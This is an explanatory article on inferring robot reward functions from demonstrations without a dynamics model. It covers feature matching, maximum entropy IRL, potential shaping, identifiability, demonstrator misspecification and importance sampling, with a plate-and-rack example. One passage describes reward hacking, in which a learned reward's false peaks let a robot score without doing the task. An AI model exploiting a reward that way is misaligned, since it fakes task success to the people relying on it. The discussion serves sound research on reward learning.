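# Learning robot reward functions from demonstrations without a dynamics model, and checking that they are safe

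## Why infer a reward, and what "model-free" means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods take recordings of someone doing a task and infer a numerical rule for how good each situation is for that task. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies the rule and a program searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well under it. Roboticists use IRL when people can show a task more easily than they can specify it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each.

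Early IRL methods generally assumed a dynamics model, which describes the situation that follows from each action. For route planning, a road map is nearly such a model. An accurate model is much harder to get for a robot arm that slides dishes against a wire rack, and this is the main reason for interest in methods that work without one.

### An arm, a plate and a rack

Suppose a robot arm has to put a plate in a dish rack. The *state* at any moment includes the arm's joint angles and speeds and the plate's position. An *action* is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what the robot observes, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone doing the task, sometimes without the actions.

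A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state-action pair, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers along it. Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Control engineering papers often use a cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

In a simplified example, the reward depends on three features: whether the plate ends up in the rack (weight +10), the number of hard contacts (−3 each) and the time taken (−0.5 per second). The arm has only three possible motions.

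| Motion | Plate placed | Hard contacts | Seconds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 − 0 − 4 = 6 |
| Fast | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 − 0 − 5 = −5 |

The triples (1, 0, 8), (1, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 10) are the *feature counts* of the motions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer fixes the weights and the program finds the gentle motion. In IRL, the program receives recordings of the gentle motion, perhaps with a few fast ones, and has to find weights that explain the recordings.

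### When copying is enough

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the demonstrator's actions. Behavioural cloning does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has little relevant data and makes larger errors. A standard remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the robot runs its own policy, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset.

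Copying the demonstrations is often enough. Inferring a reward adds work for little gain if the arm will work with the same rack and plates as in the recordings, the demonstrator steered that same arm, and someone can supply corrections.

The case for inferring a reward is strongest when the situation or the robot changes. Gammelli and colleagues compare two ways of learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never used. A reward based on high speed limits and few stop signs can still be used to rank the roads there. Similarly, a motion that suits a human arm or a lighter robot may not suit the robot that has to perform it, but the preference for unbroken plates still applies. According to Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learned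 reward can be used unchanged if the new agent shares the old environment and goals, and remains a useful basis if the differences are mild.

Inferring a reward can also help when demonstrators make mistakes. Suppose someone records ten plate motions, nine gentle and one so fast that it bangs the plate. A policy that copies them faithfully would bang the plate about one time in ten, while a robot maximising an inferred reward that favours gentle motions over fast ones would never choose to. This advantage depends on correctly modelling how the demonstrator errs, although ranked demonstrations, in which people say which recording is better, relax that requirement.

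*BC-IRL* (2023) lists freedom from compounding errors as another benefit of IRL over direct imitation. The robot learns to recover from its own mistakes because it encounters them while training a new policy on the inferred reward by reinforcement learning. This benefit deserves less weight because that training requires trial runs or a good simulator.

### The classical loop

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition. Number the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action 1, let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

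(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values under the demonstrator's policy, and the bracket before it compares where action 1 and action a lead. Both depend on transition probabilities, so checking whether a candidate R satisfies the condition requires a dynamics model. The condition also admits far too many rewards, including R = 0 for any behaviour, so Ng and Russell added heuristics to select a reward that separates the observed policy from others as widely as possible.

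Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into an iterative algorithm. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's expected return is the dot product of the weight vector and the policy's *feature expectations*, its average discounted feature counts. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed length, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
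3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise solve for the best policy under the new weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of that policy, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 4 requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Step 5 needs either a dynamics model or enough runs of the policy to average over. In their grid experiments, Abbeel and Ng solved step 4 exactly with value iteration, which uses known transition probabilities to calculate the value of each state. They said they did not use the demonstrations to learn those probabilities. In their driving simulator, they ran the loop for 30 rounds on a discretised version of the problem. Without a model, a robot arm would have to learn and evaluate each policy through physical attempts. If each round took 1,000 attempts of ten seconds (an invented but reasonable figure), 30 rounds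 would keep the arm moving for about 83 hours, much of that time under rewards that were still being learned.

The loop produces a good policy. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and the weights are bounded in size. Then if a policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within ε, its return under the true reward differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng noted that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to anyone who wants to inspect the learned reward or use it on another robot.

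In experiments on a 128 by 128 grid, the loop approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a method that repeated the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because the loop was given the exact dynamics and features that could express the true reward, and the copying method had neither. In the driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five styles, including one of hitting as many cars as possible. For that style the loop gave collisions a positive weight of 0.234, since IRL infers what the demonstrator pursued, whether good or bad.

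### The maximum entropy model and its normalising sum

Matching feature counts leaves an ambiguity, because many different mixtures of behaviour have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by choosing, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated counts, the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the least committed one. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

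p(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories.

Motions with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. For the plate, exp(6) is 403.43, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(−5) is 0.007, so their sum Z is 410.82. The gentle motion has probability 0.982, the fast one 0.018 and the idle one about 0.00002.

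Learning adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each adjustment follows the difference between the demonstrated feature counts and the expected counts under the model. Nine gentle recordings and one fast one average 0.2 contacts and 7.6 seconds, whereas the current weights predict 0.04 contacts and 7.93 seconds. The contact weight should therefore rise a little from −3 towards zero, and the penalty on seconds should grow. Both changes make fast motions more probable. They also change every return, and therefore Z.

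Computing Z is trivial with three motions. But an arm with seven joints and only three possible commands per joint has 2,187 possible actions at each step, which gives around 10³³⁴ command sequences over 100 steps. We can't safely leave most of them out, because including a single overlooked motion with a return of 9 would add about 8,100 to Z and cut the probability of the gentle motion from 0.982 to 0.047. The trajectories with high returns under the current weights contribute most to Z, which is called the *partition function*, and finding them means solving the reinforcement learning problem again.

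Ziebart and colleagues used a recursion to avoid enumerating every trajectory. A backward pass starts at the possible end states and computes each state's share of Z from the shares of its successors. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state. Both passes need the transition probabilities and a list of states. When outcomes are random, the formula for p(trajectory) also includes the probability of each transition as a factor, and the recursion relies on the assumption that this randomness has little effect on behaviour.

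Their application suited these demands. They modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh on a road network of more than 300,000 segments, where turning left reliably leads to the street on the left. Even so, they restricted the sum to reasonably good paths to save time. A torque-controlled arm has no such map and no finite list of states, so methods for unknown dynamics either estimate Z from a sample of trajectories or avoid it. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain the sampling approach for guided cost learning.

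### Noisily rational demonstrators

A similar formula, the Boltzmann model, describes single choices instead of whole trajectories. A demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting as well as possible. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and at β = 0 the choice is random. If the demonstrator chooses once, at the start, between the gentle motion (worth 6) and the fast one (worth 2), the probability of choosing the gentle motion is 98 per cent when β = 1 but only 60 per cent when β = 0.1.

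The maximum entropy model and the action-by-action model can give the same path different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues drew three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of a third. The action-by-action model (with β = 1) splits the probability equally at the first fork, so the path with its own first step gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. On the taxi data, the maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, slightly more than the action-by-action model's 77.3 per cent.

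Both formulas are assumptions about how people behave, not findings. Halving β and doubling every reward leaves the Boltzmann model's predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences using demonstrations alone. The problem goes beyond scale. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot in general infer a demonstrator's reward and behaviour model together. A method has to assume the behaviour model or learn it from other data, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that no such model will be entirely right outside very narrow domains. Removing the dynamics model from IRL does not remove the assumption about behaviour.

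### Three meanings of "model-free"

Authors use "model-free" for at least three different conditions, and a method can meet one and fail another.

*No model is given.* The engineer writes down no equations of motion. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) uses "model-free" in roughly this way when it contrasts both reinforcement learning and imitation learning with methods built on explicit models of contact. A program that meets only this condition may still fit its own dynamics model from data.

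*No model is learned.* Gammelli and colleagues follow the usual reinforcement learning convention, in which a model-free method learns directly from experience and planning with a model, whether fitted or known, counts as model-based. The experience usually comes from the robot acting.

*No trial runs are needed during inference.* The program works from existing recordings and never moves the robot. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses trajectories collected beforehand, with no online exploration. "Offline" is a more exact word for this than "model-free", because an offline method can still fit a dynamics model to its recordings.

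The literature often mixes these three meanings of "model-free". *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) presents a "no model case" of Ng and Russell's method. This version estimates the value of each policy from Monte Carlo runs, so it needs those runs but no transition matrix. A program that only draws samples from a simulator is also model-free by the convention of reinforcement learning, although someone had to write the physics into the simulator, and the result may not transfer to a real arm.

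For robots, the most useful definition of model-free reward inference is inference that needs no dynamics model, given or learned. It may still need trial runs, and safety depends partly on how many there are and what partly learned reward the arm follows during them. Tsuji and colleagues point out that trial and error in contact-rich tasks wears out hardware and that exploration tends to exceed safety limits. An offline method avoids trial runs during inference, but getting a policy from the finished reward still requires a dynamics model, a simulator or practice on the robot, unless the method has already learned a policy along the way.

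## Deciding what the reward may depend on, given what demonstrations can reveal

Before running any IRL method, an engineer has to choose whether the reward depends on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. The choice matters because many rewards explain the same demonstrations but can lead to different behavior on another robot or in another kitchen.

The plate example already has this problem. Let p be the reward for placing the plate, c the penalty for each hard contact and t the penalty for each second, and suppose the demonstrator always makes the gentle motion. That motion is at least as good as the fast one if c ≥ 2t, and at least as good as the idle one if p ≥ −2t. The true weights (p = 10, c = 3, t = 0.5) meet both conditions, but so do the same penalties with p = 0, which gives the robot no reward for placing the plate. The gentle motion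 then scores −4, the idle one −5 and the fast one −8, so the gentle motion wins only because it avoids hard contacts and ends sooner than the idle one. With these weights, the robot would leave the plate on the counter if it could stop after one second, because that would score −0.5.

Recording more gentle motions doesn't help, because neither condition depends on how many recordings there are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave several candidates. By their test, the data are good enough for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. The plate recordings pass this test for choosing among the three motions but fail it once the counter becomes an option. Later processing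 can't fix this, because if a quantity such as Q(s, a) is too ambiguous for some use, so is everything computed from it.

### Potential shaping

One family of equivalent rewards is especially important for robots. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

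Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, known as potential shaping, never alters which policy is best. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. The final state has potential zero by convention, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

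Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward other than adding potentials or multiplying by a positive number can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. Engineers add potentials because a well-chosen one can greatly shorten training. A shaped reward is therefore not a defect as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

### What happens when actions lead somewhere else

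Suppose the robot starts in state S, where action a leads to X and action b leads to Y. The reward is 1 in X and 2 in Y, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, action a is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and action b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now give Y a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Taking b in S earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving Y costs 5, which turns its reward from 2 into −3. The value of b is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8, as before. An IRL program cannot distinguish this reward from the true one using demonstrations of b.

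Suppose the program has stored the shaped reward as a function of state and action: 0 for a in S, 4.5 for b in S, 1 in X and −3 in Y. Then someone changes the robot so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. On a real arm, this might happen if the gripper is remounted so that the same motor command turns the wrist the other way.

| Action in S | True return, before | Shaped return, before | True return, after | Shaped return, after |
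|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| b | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

After the swap, the stored reward favours b by a wide margin, although a is truly better. This happens because the bonus of 4.5 is attached to action b and the matching deduction to state Y, and the two no longer occur together.

Letting the reward also depend on the next state does not reliably solve this problem. The bonus could then belong to the move from S to Y, whichever action causes it, but the original recordings contain no case of action a leading to Y. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards of transitions that cannot occur under the original dynamics can take any value without affecting the expected rewards under those dynamics. A neural network would still assign a reward to action a leading to Y, but without any data to support it.

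### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed removing the action from the reward. They call a learned reward *disentangled* over a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. They assume a noisily rational demonstrator, similar to the Boltzmann demonstrator, and prove two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state.

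- If the learned reward also depends only on the state and reproduces the demonstrator's policy, and if the training dynamics are *decomposable*, then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.
- If a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, it must depend only on the state.

The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. For example, X and Y are linked because both can follow S. States can also be linked indirectly, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C.

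To prove the first theorem, suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by φ(s) but gives the same action probabilities. Then φ(s) must be a shaping term, equal to γ times the expected potential of the next state minus the potential of s. Since φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, all the states that can follow s must share one potential. If links connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and φ is constant. In the example, this rules out a potential of 5 at Y and 0 at X.

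Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this condition needs repair because Fu and colleagues do not say precisely what the available actions must be able to do. Suppose that letting go of a plate leaves it standing half the time and slipped half the time, and that the only alternative is to keep holding it. The standing and slipped states are linked, but the demonstrator's choices reveal only the average of their rewards. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a reward of 4 for standing and −2 for slipped from the reverse, since both average 1. On a better rack, where the plate stands nine times in ten, the averages become 3.4 and −1.4. Cao and colleagues therefore require either that each action have only one possible outcome or that each state offer at least as many actions with independent outcome probabilities as it has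 possible next states.

Even then, the theorem determines the reward only up to an unknown constant added to every state. This constant is harmless in a task that never ends, as the theorem assumes, but it can change which behavior is best if the robot can affect how long an episode lasts. In the plate example, adding 6 points per second raises the total reward for the gentle motion from 6 to 54 and for idling from −5 to 55, so the robot would idle. The engineer can avoid this by giving all episodes the same length or by setting the reward per second by hand.

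The more serious limitation of such a reward is that it cannot represent effort or jerk. Effort depends on motor torque, which is the action. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on several successive moments, so adding up separate scores for each state of angles and speeds cannot capture it. If the demonstrator cares about either, the assumption of both theorems is false, and fitting a state-only reward to smooth demonstrations may produce a spurious preference for certain positions.

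One could add the last motor command to the state. This satisfies the wording of the theorem but recreates the earlier problem, because "in Y, having taken a" is then a new state that no recording contains. A safer compromise is to learn an unrestricted function of variables like position and contact, and add a penalty of fixed form, such as one weight times squared torque. Because all states share that weight, the penalty cannot favor one action in only one state. The two theorems don't cover this combination, so it still needs testing on changed dynamics.

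### How much the recordings determine

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the reward may depend on actions. They assume that we know the dynamics, the discount factor, the demonstrator's noise level λ and the probability π(a | s) of every action in every state. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward explains the behaviour and has v as its value function:

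r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The recordings do not constrain v. With 16 states and four actions, the reward has 64 unknown numbers. The action probabilities provide 48 independent constraints, leaving 16 numbers free, one per state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), which rewards the robot for doing whatever the demonstrator usually did. This reward fits the recordings perfectly but contains no more information about the goal than a copied policy does. In a simulated task of this size, Fu and colleagues' algorithm, AIRL, recovered the true reward when they let the reward depend only on the state, and a shaped reward when they let it depend on the action too.

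A second environment removes most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues show that a demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if they pursue the same reward under two sufficiently different dynamics, or with two different discount factors. In the swap example, the demonstrator chooses b before the change and a after it. The true reward predicts both choices, while the shaped one predicts b both times, so a single recording after the swap rules out the shaped reward. Starting the robot from more positions in the unchanged kitchen would not help, because shaping preserves the best action in every state.

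The requirement that the two environments be "sufficiently different" is demanding in practice. The calculation solves a system of linear equations, and when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities become large errors in the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Amin and Singh, also studied ways to remove the ambiguity. According to Cao and colleagues, it showed that several well-chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. The scale remains unknown in that setting because the demonstrator has no known noise level to measure it against.

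A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. People behave differently with two seconds left than with twenty, which helps separate what they want now from what they are preparing for. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment is enough if the reward doesn't change over time, the reward at the deadline is known, and the available actions allow sufficiently varied paths through all the states. But the engineer then has to estimate a separate policy for each amount of time remaining, which takes many more recordings.

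### Keeping every reward that fits

Some methods leave the ambiguity unresolved and compute the *feasible reward set*, meaning all rewards consistent with the data. Ng and Russell's optimality condition describes such a set for one perfect demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect ones. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper bound ε on how far that person's expected return falls short of the best possible. The program keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their bound.

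In the plate example, suppose the placement reward is fixed at 10 and the cost of a second at 0.5. A demonstrator who always makes the gentle motion, with ε = 0, shows that the cost c of a hard contact is at least 1, but sets no upper limit on it. A clumsier demonstrator who always makes the fast motion, with ε declared to be 4, does set one. The fast motion falls short of the gentle one by 2c − 2, so c can be at most 3. This limit depends on the declared ε. It rises to 6 if ε = 10 and falls to 2 if ε = 2, which would exclude the true cost of 3.

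Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of time they spend in previously unvisited state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators visited 200 pairs and the new one spends a tenth of the time elsewhere, the set is guaranteed to shrink if ε is below 0.0005. This threshold is less strict than it looks because the theory scales rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs, so with 400 pairs the average reward is only 0.0025.

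They also bound how poorly the truly best policy could score under any reward left in the set. One bound is small when a mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy. The other can be small without a near-optimal demonstrator, but only if the declared limits are nearly exact and the demonstrators are varied enough that every badly wrong reward violates one of those limits. I expect the first condition to be easier to meet with human operators, because it is hard to state precisely how far they fall short of the best policy.

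Kim and colleagues call their method model-free because it assumes no probability model of the demonstrators. Its exact constraints do contain the transition probabilities, although Kim and colleagues also give an offline algorithm for larger problems. Their experiments use grid worlds and language model fine-tuning, so they provide no direct evidence about robot arms. A constant reward satisfies the constraints, as it does Ng and Russell's condition, so the optimization program needs a further criterion to exclude it.

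### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Most methods instead assume a formula for how people err, and they can learn the wrong reward if that formula is wrong. Suppose an operator wants gentle motions but, because of a slow connection, bangs the plate in seven recordings out of ten. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the fast motion must have the higher return, by ln(7/3) or about 0.85. If the other weights are right, the learned penalty for a hard contact is 0.58 instead of 3, and the robot will choose the fast motion and bang the plate. If the operator bangs it in only four recordings out of ten, the learned penalty is 1.20. The gentle motion is still best, but the robot will take at most 4.8 extra seconds to avoid two hard contacts, where the true reward justifies 12.

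Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such errors in general. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises their results as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. Even with unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour gets the right optimal policies only if the real demonstrator's most frequent actions are the optimal ones. The operator who bangs four plates in ten meets that condition, but the one who bangs seven does not. *Supervised Reward Inference* also cites a result by Hong and colleagues that is more worrying for motor control. With continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the behaviour model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters.

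The demonstrator's understanding of the robot also matters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies and includes the dynamics in that model. On that definition, an operator who thinks the arm brakes faster than it does can distort the learned reward as much as one with unsteady hands.

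*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on many examples of behaviour whose true rewards are known, instead of choosing a formula. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward of a given state. The trained network can then predict the reward for a new task from behaviour in that task, with no trial runs during inference. As the training data grow, the prediction approaches the reward that a Bayesian would expect given the behaviour. This guarantee assumes that the network is flexible enough, that the training states cover the whole state space and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The last assumption fails if an operator's habits differ from those in the training data.

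The experiments used a simulated arm and simulated demonstrators. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed only the hand reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the object's starting distance and 1 is the goal, policies trained on the predicted reward averaged 0.82, against 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning and two adversarial methods scored about 0. The comparison favours the new method, because the others expect demonstrations of the task itself and were never shown the object moving. The new method had also trained on 12.8 million labelled states, 10,000 for each of 1,280 tasks.

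Simpler tasks need far fewer labelled states. For reaching, with demonstrations that circled the wrong spot, 80,000 labelled states gave a score of 0.79, compared with 0.96 for the true reward, and 8,000 gave 0.50. The coverage of the training states mattered more than the theory alone might suggest. When they missed regions that a policy might explore, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks that a robot could exploit without doing the task (*reward hacking*).

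### Collecting the demonstrations

These results favour varied recordings over more recordings of the same kind. If the reward has to work on several arms or grippers, some recordings should use different arms or grippers, with the task and its priorities held fixed. A hundred more recordings on one arm would give more precise estimates of the same action probabilities but would not reduce the shaping ambiguity. Repeated recordings from the same starting state are still useful, because one recording isn't enough to estimate how often the person makes a given choice.

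It also helps to measure the operator's errors separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier work in which researchers gave people tasks with known rewards and used the results to estimate how noisily they act or what they wrongly believe about the dynamics. Before demonstrating the dish rack task, an operator could spend a few minutes moving the gripper to marked points. If the gripper regularly overshoots, the engineer knows that overshooting near the rack is not a preference.

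Hazards need the most planning. Suppose a glass stands on the counter and no motion in the recordings, or among the alternatives the program considers, comes near it. The number of broken glasses is zero in every case, so a weight of −100 on that number fits as well as 0 or +100. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations provide no information about the rewards of states the demonstrator cannot reach. The learned weight will therefore depend only on its starting value or the program's preference for small weights, and will usually be close to zero.

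A demonstration in which the person goes around the glass is better, but it gives only a lower limit on the penalty for breaking it. If the detour takes two extra seconds at 0.5 points each, the penalty must be at least 1 point, but it could be 1.5 or 1,000. In a kitchen where the detour takes ten extra seconds, a robot that has learned a penalty of 1.5 will go through the glass. Recordings should therefore show the person passing up a shortcut through each hazard and taking a detour at least as long as any the robot will face later. Where nobody can safely stage such a choice, as with a person's hand in the rack, the engineer has to set the penalty directly or impose a limit outside the reward.

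## Estimating a reward from sampled robot motions

Once an engineer has decided what the reward may depend on, maximum entropy IRL still needs Z, the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which are too numerous for a program to list. *Importance sampling* estimates Z from a sample of trajectories that the robot performs. The program divides exp(return) for each trajectory τ by q(τ), the probability that the robot would produce it, and averages the results. The division gives more weight to trajectories that the robot is less likely to produce, much as pollsters give extra weight to groups that their sample under-represents.

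### The likelihood and its gradient

Let θ stand for the reward's parameters, which are three weights in the plate example and thousands of numbers in a neural network. Let R(τ) be the return of τ under those parameters. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, give the negative log-likelihood for N demonstrations and M sampled trajectories. With rewards in place of their costs, it reads

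L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)],

where i runs over the demonstrations and j over the samples. The first term falls as the demonstrations' returns rise. On its own, it would reward the program for giving every motion an enormous return. The second term is the estimate of log Z, and it rises with the returns of the sampled motions. The program can therefore lower L only by making the demonstrations score well compared with the alternatives.

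To get the gradient, write wⱼ for exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ). The sampler does not depend on θ, so the derivative of wⱼ is wⱼ times the derivative of R(τⱼ), and differentiating the logarithm divides by the sum of the weights:

dL/dθ = −(1/N) Σ dR(τᵢ)/dθ + Σ (wⱼ / Σw) dR(τⱼ)/dθ.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, dR/dθ is the feature counts, and the gradient is the model's expected counts minus the demonstrated counts. Ziebart and colleagues' method uses the same gradient, but it computes the expected counts with passes through the transition probabilities, whereas this method estimates them with a weighted average over samples. If the reward is a neural network, backpropagation computes dR/dθ.

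### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities, which are unknown for a real arm. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) showed that the transition probabilities cancel when the model's probability for a trajectory is divided by the sampler's. For example, if a trajectory includes a slip that happens three times in ten, both probabilities contain the factor 0.3, so the division removes it. Only the action probabilities remain, and these are known because the program chose the commands.

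The arm can only produce motions that are physically possible, so motions sampled on it already reflect its dynamics. Collecting these samples requires trial runs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that sampling-based methods avoid learning the dynamics explicitly but need many trajectories.

### Ten draws of the plate motions

Suppose an untrained robot mostly idles.

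| Motion | exp(return) | Chance per draw | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 403.43 | 0.05 | 8,069 |
| Fast | 7.39 | 0.15 | 49.3 |
| Idle | 0.007 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Multiplying each weight by its probability and adding the results gives 410.8, the true Z, so the estimate is right on average. But no batch of ten draws gives an estimate close to the true Z, because the estimate is at most 49 without a gentle motion and at least 807 with at least one. The chance of drawing no gentle motions is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A typical batch without one has two fast motions and eight idle ones, and its estimate is 9.9, about 42 times too small. A batch with one gentle motion, one fast and eight idle gives an estimate of 812, about twice the true value.

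The gradient is also wrong. In the batch with two fast motions, those two carry 99.9 per cent of the weight, so the program estimates that its current reward produces an average of 2.0 contacts and 4.0 seconds. The recordings (nine gentle, one fast) average 0.2 contacts and 7.6 seconds. The program therefore raises the penalty on contacts and lowers the penalty on seconds, while the exact calculation would change both in the opposite direction.

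### Random samples and samples near the demonstrations

Work on these methods has largely been a search for a better sampler. Relative entropy IRL, from Boularias and colleagues, looks for the trajectory distribution closest to that of a baseline policy that also matches the demonstrator's feature counts within a set tolerance. The samples may come from any policy that gives the relevant motions some probability, and the racetrack and grid experiments used uniformly random actions.

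This worked in small problems. On a 50 by 50 grid with ten demonstrations, Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the true one from only ten random trajectories. A maximum entropy method that first fitted a dynamics model to its samples missed the reward at the goal because the fitted model was inaccurate. On a simulated racetrack, where the maximum entropy method received a list of the possible next states, both methods did well. In a simulated ball-in-a-cup game, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time once their method had 1,000 sampled trajectories. However, the features included whether the ball was in the cup, so the engineers had already specified much of the reward. Random torques on a real arm would almost never put a plate in a rack, so the sampler would have the same problem as the idling robot above.

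In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) developed path integral IRL, which samples motions near the demonstrations. It assumes only that a demonstration is better than similar motions, and it penalises the absolute size of the feature weights so that unhelpful features drop out. They used it to learn how an arm should choose among postures that put its hand in the same place, and to learn a cost for planning grasping motions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that path integral methods scale well to continuous spaces of many dimensions but are sensitive to the choice of samples.

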